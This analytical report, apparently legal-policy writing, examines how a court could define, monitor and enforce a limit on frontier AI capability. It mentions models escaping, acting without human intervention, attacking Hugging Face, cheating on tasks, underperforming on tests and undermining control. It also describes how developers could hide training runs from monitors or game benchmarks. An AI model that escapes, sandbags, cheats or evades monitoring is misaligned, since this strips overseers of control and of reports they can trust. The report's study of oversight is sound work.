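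According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. Freezing the scale would not fix this. An order that relied only on the index would permit a company to train a model solely for biology or for breaking into computers.

A high score also does not guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index. The order concerns whether a model is better than its predecessors, not whether it is good enough to hire, so this result is a weaker objection to a legal limit than it first seems. But it does suggest that a model's score could rise or fall by several index points without much change in what customers, or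 an attacker, could do with it.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of task they can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. A time horizon is much easier to explain to a judge than a score of 166.

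METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation gets the figure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Software scores most of the results. Staff check for runs in which the model cheated and for runs that ended because it had too little computing power. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

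METR then fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

> ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the model's chance of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The number α is higher for stronger models, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If α were 6 and β were 0.6, with time in minutes, the 50% horizon would be 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. For an 80% chance the odds are four to one, the logarithm is 1.39, and the horizon of the same model drops to about three and a half hours. An order would therefore have to specify the success rate as well as the length.

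Time horizons have grown very fast. Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 4 minutes, and METR puts that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached a working week in November. Faisal reports that the frontier time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The error margins have grown too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it covers about 13 months of progress. METR warned on its page that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*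 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

Much of the error comes from the small number of tasks. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and estimated that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. Running a model six times on each task gives not much more information than running it once, because the results are usually the same. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, compared with the roughly 60% that the standard curve predicts.

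The result also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, though GPT-5 had not changed. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite had times from people who had done them. METR relied on estimates for the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, but the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version. The second result is useful to a court comparing a new model with an old one, because any error in the human times affects both models and much of it cancels out. An order that compared two models on the same tasks would therefore be less affected than one that forbade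 models "with a horizon above 40 hours", which would be subject to the full error.

Equal ratios between time horizons don't always mean equal progress. On METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current models are far past that range, but difficulty could also rise unevenly among longer tasks. A rule that forbade any model with twice the baseline's horizon might then be stricter or more lenient than the court intended.

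The time horizon also measures only a narrow kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. Models also do worse when no program can check the answer. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's ratings for this kind of task had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

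The gap between test tasks and office work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference may come from employees giving models tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. The comparison also tested an extrapolation, not METR's direct measurements. Still, a judge who read "40 hours" as a week of an ordinary employee's work would greatly overestimate what the model can do.

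### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI developers' safety policies set thresholds for specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or automating AI research. A model that crosses one triggers stronger safeguards. The thresholds are usually described in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 policy, for instance, set its "High" biological threshold at a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

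To decide whether a model has reached such a threshold, staff collect several kinds of evidence. They give it expert-level exam questions, have it attack simulated computer networks, or run trials in which some novices attempt laboratory-style tasks with the model's help and others without it. The trials provide the most direct evidence, but they are slow and imprecise. If 20% of 50 novices succeed without the model and 30% of another 50 succeed with it, the difference is ten points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Senior staff then have to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in this way.

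Outside experts with good access may not be able to settle the matter either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The reviewers saw a private version of the company's report and a lot of unpublished data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A court would need stronger evidence than that to punish anyone for contempt.

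A more basic problem with danger thresholds is that they are fixed levels, while the requested order compares new models with old ones. If today's models are below a threshold, a company could improve them a great deal before reaching it, and could improve their mathematics or French indefinitely. If today's models are already above it, the threshold cannot distinguish them from their successors, and enforcing it would take existing products off the market, which the nonprofits have not requested. The nonprofits could instead ask for a limit on improvement in the dangerous fields alone. That would match the harms in their complaint much more closely than a limit on general capability. Companies could still build a better tutor or translator if they could do so without also making the model better at hacking, which is doubtful because the skills of writing software and breaking into it overlap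 heavily.

### Clarity, timing and gaming

| Measure | How clear it is | Whether it works before training ends | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted models | Completely clear | Yes, since any new model is off the list | Improve the tools around a listed model |
| Training compute | Clear once the order defines what to count | Yes, since the developer plans the total | Use better algorithms, or more computation at the time of use |
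| Capability index | A clear number, but one that moves as the tests change | Partly, by testing unfinished versions | Build a specialised model |
| Time horizon | Easy to grasp but imprecise at the frontier | Partly, at a week or two per round | Neglect the few tasks that decide the score |
| Danger thresholds | Vague, with much left to expert judgment | Rarely | Dispute the judgment |

A company that learns of a violation only after training has already built the forbidden model. Developers can forecast some results from smaller training runs. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described predicting the model's final error at guessing the next word from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Forecasts of specific skills were less dependable. A practical court order would require the company to test saved copies of the model at set points during training, with quick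 automatic tests at each point and slower tests near the end.

A legal limit would also give developers a reason to want low scores. They now want high ones, and people who worry about gaming mostly worry about inflated scores. *How to game the METR plot*, written about an earlier version of METR's suite, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so a developer could raise its model's horizon noticeably by training on similar problems and passing one or two more tasks. Under an injunction, a company could instead leave those topics out of its training and keep its score low while the model improved at everything else. Using enough secret tests makes both tactics harder.

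A model may also score below its true ability. A court should therefore treat a score under the legal limit as evidence of compliance, not proof, and require testers to check for this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that METR checked GPT-5 for underperformance.

### What a workable definition would combine

The measures have different weaknesses, so an order could use each where it works best. Models on a list of those that existed on 12 November would need no testing. Training a new model with more than, for example, a tenth of the compute used for the baseline's most heavily trained model would trigger a duty to forecast and test. Large amounts of further training on a listed model would trigger the same duty. A small research model would fall below the compute threshold and be exempt, unless its developer had trained it specifically for biology or cyberattack.

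For the verdict itself, the rule might read:

> A model exceeds the Baseline if it outscores every Schedule A model by more than the margin of error, either on average across the Schedule B tests or in any one of cyberattack, biological weapons and AI research. The testers must run the new model and the Schedule A models on the same tasks, with the tools and computing power in Schedule C.

The average could use Epoch's formula with a frozen set of benchmarks, and the tests for AI research could include the long software tasks behind METR's time horizon. Fixing the tools and computing power prevents a company from giving the old model better tools or more computing power than the new one. Because the rule names three dangers instead of 41 separate tests, the chance that an equally capable model would fail at least one by chance drops from 65% to about 7%. The court could lower this risk further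 by retesting any model that failed narrowly.

The hypothetical model B would pass, because its average lead of one point is well within the margin of error and it scores lower than the baseline in biology. If its nine-point gain in programming led to a similar gain on the cyberattack tests, it would fail, and the company would have to stop training it or remove that ability. Whether GPT-6 Astra would pass when measured against Fable 5.1 would depend on whether the two-point difference on the index exceeded the margin of error, and on its results in the three dangerous fields.

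The margin gives each company some room above the baseline. Comparing every new model with the models of 12 November, rather than with the last one to pass, would prevent capability from rising one small step at a time, which the nonprofits might otherwise object to. The tests would become outdated sooner than the rule, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks. METR had to extend its suite within a year of enlarging it. But if the companies obeyed the order, their models would stay near the baseline and the same tests could be used for years, as long as nobody leaked them.

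## How a court would monitor compliance and punish a breach

A San Francisco judge handles many cases with a few clerks and research attorneys, none of whom is likely to know how to read a training log. If the judge granted the capability limit or the autonomous-research ban, someone else would have to check whether five companies were obeying it, and the judge would need penalties large enough to matter to them. California law gives judges fairly broad options for outside monitoring but surprisingly limited penalties.

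### People who could check for the court

The cheapest way to monitor compliance is to have the companies report on themselves. An order could require a named officer to swear each month to a list of every training run above a set size, with each run's forecasts and test results. A knowingly false statement would be perjury. A California appeals court used a version of this in August 2020. It let Uber and Lyft keep treating drivers as contractors while they appealed an injunction, on the condition that each chief executive swear that the company had a plan to comply if it lost.

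An officer can swear only to what the company knows. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that after the July escape at OpenAI, several developers were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of other incidents in which models had acted without human intervention. If that is right, an officer could honestly but wrongly swear that no agent had chosen its own experiments.

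Section 730 of California's Evidence Code lets a judge appoint an independent expert to investigate, write a report and testify. The judge sets the fee and can divide it between the parties. The section covers the period before and during a trial, so it is better suited to answering a single question, such as whether a model already exceeds the limit, than to years of supervision after a judgment.

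Under section 639 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court can send particular factual disputes, including disputes about carrying out an order, to a referee without the parties' consent. The referee acts somewhat like a deputy judge, hearing evidence and recommending findings, but the judge must consider the matter independently before adopting them.

The Unfair Competition Law mentions only one such helper. Section 17203 allows a court to make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unlawful practice, "including the appointment of a receiver". A receiver takes control of property on the court's behalf, and in an extreme case may run a whole business. A judge is unlikely to put a receiver in charge of Google, but could more plausibly give one a narrow job, such as holding, until an appeal was over, the only permitted copy of a model that a company had trained in breach of the order.

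### Technical committees

The best-known precedent for continuing supervision of a software company is *United States v. Microsoft*, the federal antitrust case that ended in a settlement and a 2002 judgment. The judgment set up a technical committee of three experts in software design. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on its own campus. Members could interview employees, inspect documents and read the company's source code, under a duty of confidentiality.

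Much of the committee's work concerned the technical documentation for the protocols (rules for exchanging data) that Microsoft's desktop software used to communicate with its servers. Microsoft had to license these protocols so that rivals could build compatible products. The committee's engineers tested the documentation by trying to build working software from it, and reported errors to Microsoft and the plaintiffs. The work took so long that the court kept much of the judgment in force until May 2011, three and a half years past its original end date.

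The Microsoft committee was weak as a monitor in one respect, because the judgment barred its findings from evidence in enforcement proceedings and barred its members from testifying. If the committee found a violation, the government had to prove it again by other means. This restriction may have made Microsoft's engineers more candid, and the government had its own investigators. The four nonprofits have none, so they would need a committee whose findings the judge could read.

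Judge Amit Mehta's 2025 judgment in the Google search case is a more recent model, and it was not a settlement. The six-year judgment requires Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and it creates a technical committee to help carry this out, including by advising on privacy and security. Members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security. They cannot join within six months of working for Google or a competitor, or take such a job within a year of leaving the committee.

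A judge can't hand the whole dispute to such a committee. In earlier Microsoft litigation, the trial judge appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as a special master who could propose findings on the central issues. A federal appeals court cancelled the appointment in 1998 because Microsoft had not consented. California also limits how much a judge may refer to others without consent. So an AI committee could collect evidence and run tests, but the judge would have to decide whether a company had broken the order.

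### The evaluators already inside two of the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outsiders access voluntarily. Their arrangements show what a monitor can see in practice and how much a company will try to withhold.

Anthropic has gone further by giving company equipment and workspace to six employees of METR, the nonprofit whose time horizons a court might use as a test, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, and it has given up any veto over what METR publishes, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can still demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged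 material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

A redaction right can remove much of an assessment's evidence, even if these terms look narrow. That autumn, METR assessed how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, test results and AI use. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the information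 could speed up other AI developers.

That reason would carry weight in court, since the other developers include Anthropic's co-defendants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and a monitor would need those records to enforce the capability limit. Unlike METR, a court could have the monitor file the full evidence under seal, so that the judge read everything while the public read a redacted version. The nonprofits' lawyers might also see the full evidence, under an order forbidding them to show it to their clients. Using a separate monitoring team for each company would reduce the risk that one defendant's methods reached another.

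OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. On 16 November, four days after the suit, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, assessors may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining human control, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

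Two of the groups have published terms that a court monitor could not accept. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would be the most important models under the capability limit. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

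Some researchers think OpenAI has fallen well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

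Even the more open arrangement depends on the company's goodwill. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that it has no authority the company cannot revoke. A court order would fix the lack of authority, because a company that locked out the court's monitor would be in contempt. It wouldn't fix the problems of size and social closeness, because few people can assess a frontier training run, and many of them have worked for the defendants, hope to, or have friends who do. A one-year ban on taking a job with the company, as in the Google judgment, would shrink the pool further. Money is less of an obstacle. At $500,000 a year per monitor, ten monitors at each of five companies would cost about $25 million a year, which the defendants could easily pay.

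### What a monitor could observe

A monitor who relied on one kind of record would be easy to deceive.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | A large cluster of chips running day and night | Whether the chips are training a model or answering customers |
| Chip-scheduling records | Which job used which chips, and for how long | Chips rented through another firm, or a job with a misleading name |
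| Training logs and saved versions of the model | The data, the settings and the model's growing ability | Runs that the company never disclosed |
| Records of internal use | Staff or agents working with an unreleased model | A new model under an old name, or a copy on other servers |
| Reports by employees | What a project is really for | Work that few people know about, or that agents do largely alone |

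Electricity use is a less reliable sign of training than it once was. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step, and their combined power use rises and falls in a recognisable pattern. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate attempts at problems, which looks much like serving customers. A company that wanted to exceed the limit unnoticed could do most of its training this way.

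The records are more useful together. A monitor could add up all the chip time a company owned or rented and subtract what it used for customers, experiments and declared training. The company would have to explain any large remainder. This method works less well as companies grow. The hypothetical training run of about 10²⁶ operations uses 50,000 chips for 60 days, or 3 million chip-days. In a fleet of a million chips, that is 5% of the total over the same 60 days. If the company spread the run over six months, it would be under 2%, and ordinary bookkeeping errors could hide it.

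Employees could fill some of the gaps. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx told NPR. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report serious dangers from frontier models, chiefly those whose job is to manage such risks, but legislators did not write it with a court's technical committee in mind. The order should therefore forbid retaliation against anyone who talks to the monitor. Interviewing staff at random would also help, because talking to the monitor would then not mark anyone as an informer.

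### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a company plans that 60-day run and forecasts that the finished model will exceed the limit. The best time to intervene is before the run starts. Engineers will have written the forecast and reserved the chips some weeks ahead, so an order could require the company to send the monitor the forecast and the chip reservation 14 days before training. If the monitor objects, the judge can hear the dispute while the company has spent almost nothing.

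On the first day, the scheduler assigns the chips, and the site begins to draw perhaps 70 megawatts, including cooling. The monitor checks that the settings match the plan. The company then saves a copy of the model every few hours or days. The monitor could run quick tests a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the full run would cost about $144 million. Stopping halfway would save $72 million but leave a half-trained model that the company might be tempted to finish.

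During reinforcement learning, the next stage, the monitor should test more often because the model's abilities can rise quickly. The model may also start to act on the world. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the plaintiffs' leading example, the July attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development.

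After training, the monitor runs the slower comparison against the filing-date baseline. Until the monitor supplies a digital key, the servers could run the model only for the testers, which would keep the company's staff from using it. This is a court's last chance to prevent the model from helping to write its successor. Most outside testing has come later, shortly before public release, though the companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shared their most capable internal models on a schedule that did not depend on releases.

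Release is the easiest stage to monitor because anyone can test a public model, but intervening then achieves the least. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. If a company has already trained such a model, the court can order it to delete the file but can't easily confirm that no copy survives.

### Contempt of court

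If a company broke the order, the nonprofits could begin contempt proceedings themselves by filing a sworn account of the violation. They would have to prove that the order was valid and that the company knew of it, was able to comply, and wilfully failed to do so. The company could seriously contest the order's validity, because California, unlike the federal courts, generally allows a person to disobey an injunction and then argue in defence that the court had no power to issue it.

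Because contempt can lead to punishment, California treats it much like a crime. The accuser must prove a punitive charge beyond reasonable doubt, and an accused officer may refuse to testify. Judges also resolve ambiguity in the order in the accused's favour. A model that beat the baseline by slightly more than the margin of error might therefore justify an order to stop training, but not a conviction.

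Under section 1218 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the maximum penalty for each act of contempt is a $1,000 fine and five days in jail. The judge can also make the offender pay the other side's legal fees, which would probably be far more than the fine. If the judge treated every day of a 60-day training run as a separate violation, the maximum would be $60,000 and 300 days in jail, although an officer who faced more than six months could demand a jury trial.

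A court can jail the officers responsible for a company's disobedience. This is probably the strongest threat in the statute, because money can't make up for time in jail. Prosecutors can also charge wilful disobedience of a court order "as written" as a misdemeanour under the Penal Code, with up to six months in jail. The phrase "as written" gives a defendant another reason to argue over the order's wording.

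Coercive confinement under section 1219 lets the judge jail someone who refuses to do something still within their power. The confinement has no fixed term and lasts until the person complies. A judge could use it against an executive who refused to hand over training logs or the password to a cluster. It would be less useful against a forbidden training run, because once the run has finished there may be nothing left to compel. To have this power, the judge would need to order specific acts, such as surrendering every copy of the model.

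### The separate penalty in the Unfair Competition Law

Section 17207 of the Unfair Competition Law adds a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction issued under that law. When the conduct continues, each day is a separate violation. Only the attorney general, district attorneys, and some county and city lawyers can sue for the penalty, so the nonprofits could neither seek nor collect it. California's attorney general already has a case against OpenAI in the same court, so such a suit is not a remote possibility.

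At $6,000 a day, a year of defiance would cost $2.19 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, enough to cover that penalty roughly every three minutes. Meta, which took in about $200 billion, would need just under six minutes. The statute requires judges to consider the offender's wealth when they set the penalty, but they can't exceed the maximum.

The total could be far higher if a company sold a forbidden model rather than only training it. A prosecutor might argue that each customer was a separate violation, and a million customers at $6,000 each would come to $6 billion. California courts have counted in a similar way under the law's ordinary penalty provision. In 2022 an appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted the company's brochures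 and other communications individually. Nobody knows whether a court would count customers this way under section 17207. If it did, a company that released a forbidden model openly would face a heavy penalty, while one that only trained it in secret would face very little.

### Epic v. Apple

*Epic v. Apple* shows how one rich company behaved under an injunction it disliked. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued over Apple's control of the App Store. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected nearly all of Epic's claims, but she found that Apple had broken California's Unfair Competition Law by stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere. Her injunction forbade Apple to prohibit developers from including buttons or links to other ways of paying.

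Apple appealed, and the order took effect only in January 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases customers made within seven days of following a link. Its usual rate was 30%, so a developer who also paid a card processor would save nothing. Apple also dictated how the links looked and showed customers a full-screen warning before they left the app. It maintained that it had obeyed the injunction, which did not mention commissions.

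Epic went back to court, and Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025. Internal documents, many of which Apple had tried to withhold as legally privileged, showed that managers had compared the options and chosen ones that would discourage the use of links. She wrote that a finance executive had "outright lied under oath", and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges. She also banned Apple from charging any commission on linked purchases. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld the contempt finding, agreeing that such a high charge had in effect prohibited the links. But it overturned the ban on commissions because it was a punishment, which civil contempt doesn't allow, and sent the case back for the judge to consider a reasonable charge.

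AI companies would have similar ways around an order. A company forbidden to "develop" a better model might pay an outside firm to train one, or connect five permitted models into a system that outperformed any of them. The nonprofits would reply, as Epic did, that this defeated the order's purpose. They would have a harder time than Epic, because a federal judge can find civil contempt on clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and can set daily fines high enough to force compliance. In San Francisco, asking the judge to amend the order may be the better response to a loophole.

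Quick enforcement would matter more than it did in Apple's case, where fifteen months passed between the injunction taking effect and the contempt finding. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about eighteenfold in that time.

### What happens during an appeal

The losing side would appeal, and a California appeal often takes more than a year. Whether the injunction applied during the appeal would depend on its type. An appeal automatically suspends a mandatory injunction, which requires a party to do something that changes the status quo, but not a prohibitory injunction, which only forbids a party from doing something.

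The California Supreme Court explained the distinction in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* in 2021. To decide which kind of order they have, judges look at what it would do, not just whether it is worded as a prohibition. In *Daly*, a trial judge found that the county's board had broken the state's open-meetings law when it chose Dawn Rowe for a vacant seat, and he ordered the board to rescind her appointment. Rowe was already serving by then, so the Supreme Court held that the order was mandatory and that the board's appeal had suspended it. Rowe could therefore stay in office during the appeal.

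The nonprofits have phrased both requests as prohibitions, judging by EconoTimes' account. That label fits models that a company has not yet begun to train, and the capability limit would probably bind the companies from the first day. Stopping a training run partway through also looks like refraining, but taking a model away from existing customers looks more like removing Rowe. If the companies had already released models above the baseline by the time a judge ruled, their appeal might suspend the order to withdraw those models but not the ban on new training.

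The rule complicates monitoring because orders to file reports, admit a technical committee or hand over logs require action, so an appeal could suspend them too. The ban would then remain in force with nobody checking compliance. A careful judge might instead make access a condition of training, barring any company from starting a run above a certain size unless the monitor can inspect it. The companies would argue that this was in effect an order to act, and under *Daly* they might win.

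Either side could ask for an exception. The trial judge or the Court of Appeal can suspend a prohibition during an appeal, as the Court of Appeal did for Uber and Lyft after both companies warned that they might otherwise shut down in California. AI companies could similarly argue that they would have to halt projects and would lose staff, though a pause in training would not cut off the customers of their existing models.

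### Changing or ending the order

An order drafted in 2026 would be out of date for the AI industry of 2030, but California law lets a court modify or dissolve an injunction if the facts have materially changed, the law has changed, or "the ends of justice" would be served. Section 533 of the Code of Civil Procedure applies this test to preliminary injunctions, and section 3424 of the Civil Code applies it to final ones.

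A change in the law is the easiest ground to prove. If Congress set up a licensing system for frontier models, the companies could ask the judge to lift the order on the day the statute took effect. Changed facts would take longer to argue. If a company claimed that it could now control its models reliably, the judge would have to hear expert evidence. A technical committee with two years of records would be much better placed to assess the claim than witnesses hired by each side. The nonprofits could use the same provisions to seek a tighter order if the committee found that agents were evading the current one.

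The judge could also write exceptions into the original order. A company that wanted to train a particular model above the baseline, for example to detect software flaws, could apply for permission and show the committee its safeguards. OpenAI already accepts a similar condition in principle, since it has made resuming its paused training depend on new safeguards. Under an injunction, a judge would decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

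## What stopping five companies would and would not change

If all five companies obeyed the order, the developers of most of the best AI models would stop making better ones. The public would be safer only if that slowed the most dangerous work and other developers didn't soon take it over.

### The case for stopping all five at once

A company that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals, and a rival may build the more dangerous model anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this position a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory term for a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

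Some invented scores show how an order could help. Two companies get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does one point better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both, and neither would have to trust the other. California's civil penalty is far too small to change that choice, so the threat of jail for executives would matter more.

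Many people at these companies already accept that they may need to slow down together. In a July statement, employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

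In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives and called for common limits on the rate of progress, but added that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". The obstacle is probably antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. A court order would limit all five companies on the same day without any agreement between them.

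None of these people asked for the order the nonprofits want. The employees asked for the ability to slow down, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". But their statements make it harder for the companies to argue that competition has no effect on safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

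The nonprofits' case also depends on the companies using the extra time well. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, suggested how they could at a New York conference six days after the suit. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for specialised models. The companies could keep selling access to existing models while they made them more reliable, closed security holes and helped to patch critical infrastructure. The capability limit would have a similar effect on the five companies, but it would not require them to spend the time on safety.

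### How soon other developers would reach the limit

Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral are not defendants. Neither are the Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. The best data on how far such developers trail the leaders covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a general capability index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,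 gives a longer lag than Kimi's. The best open-weight model on those tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months before.

Using these measured lags to predict when the followers would reach the limit assumes that they keep their pace. The level they would have to match was already public when the nonprofits sued. Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, had set a record on Epoch's own index by 11 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

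| Measured lag | Source | When a follower would reach the public frontier of 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 93 days | Raschka | 13 February 2027 |
| Average for leading open-weight models since January 2026, four months | Epoch AI | Mid-March 2027 |
| Best American open-weight model, 177 days | Raschka | 8 May 2027 |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity, six to seven months | Barry | Mid-May to mid-June 2027 |

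Followers could arrive before these dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and a follower with the same lag would arrive in mid-January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also found that open-weight models were improving faster than closed ones. The length of task that open-weight models could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, although closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. At that rate, open-weight models would catch up in about 3.1 months (3.9 × log₂ 1.74) if closed models stopped improving.

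These dates could also be too early. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or on similar material, which would make their models look better than they are. A gap of eight to ten months would move the date to between July and September 2027. If the court's baseline also counted unreleased models, every date would be later by the length of their lead over public models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

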